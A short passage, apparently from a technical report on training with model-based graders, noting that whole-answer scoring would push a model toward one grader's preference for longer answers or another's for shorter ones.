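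Scoring the answer as a whole would also train the model toward the grader's preferences. In science, a reward based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall choices would favor the longer, more complete answers, and one based on GPT-5.6-luna's would favor the shorter ones.
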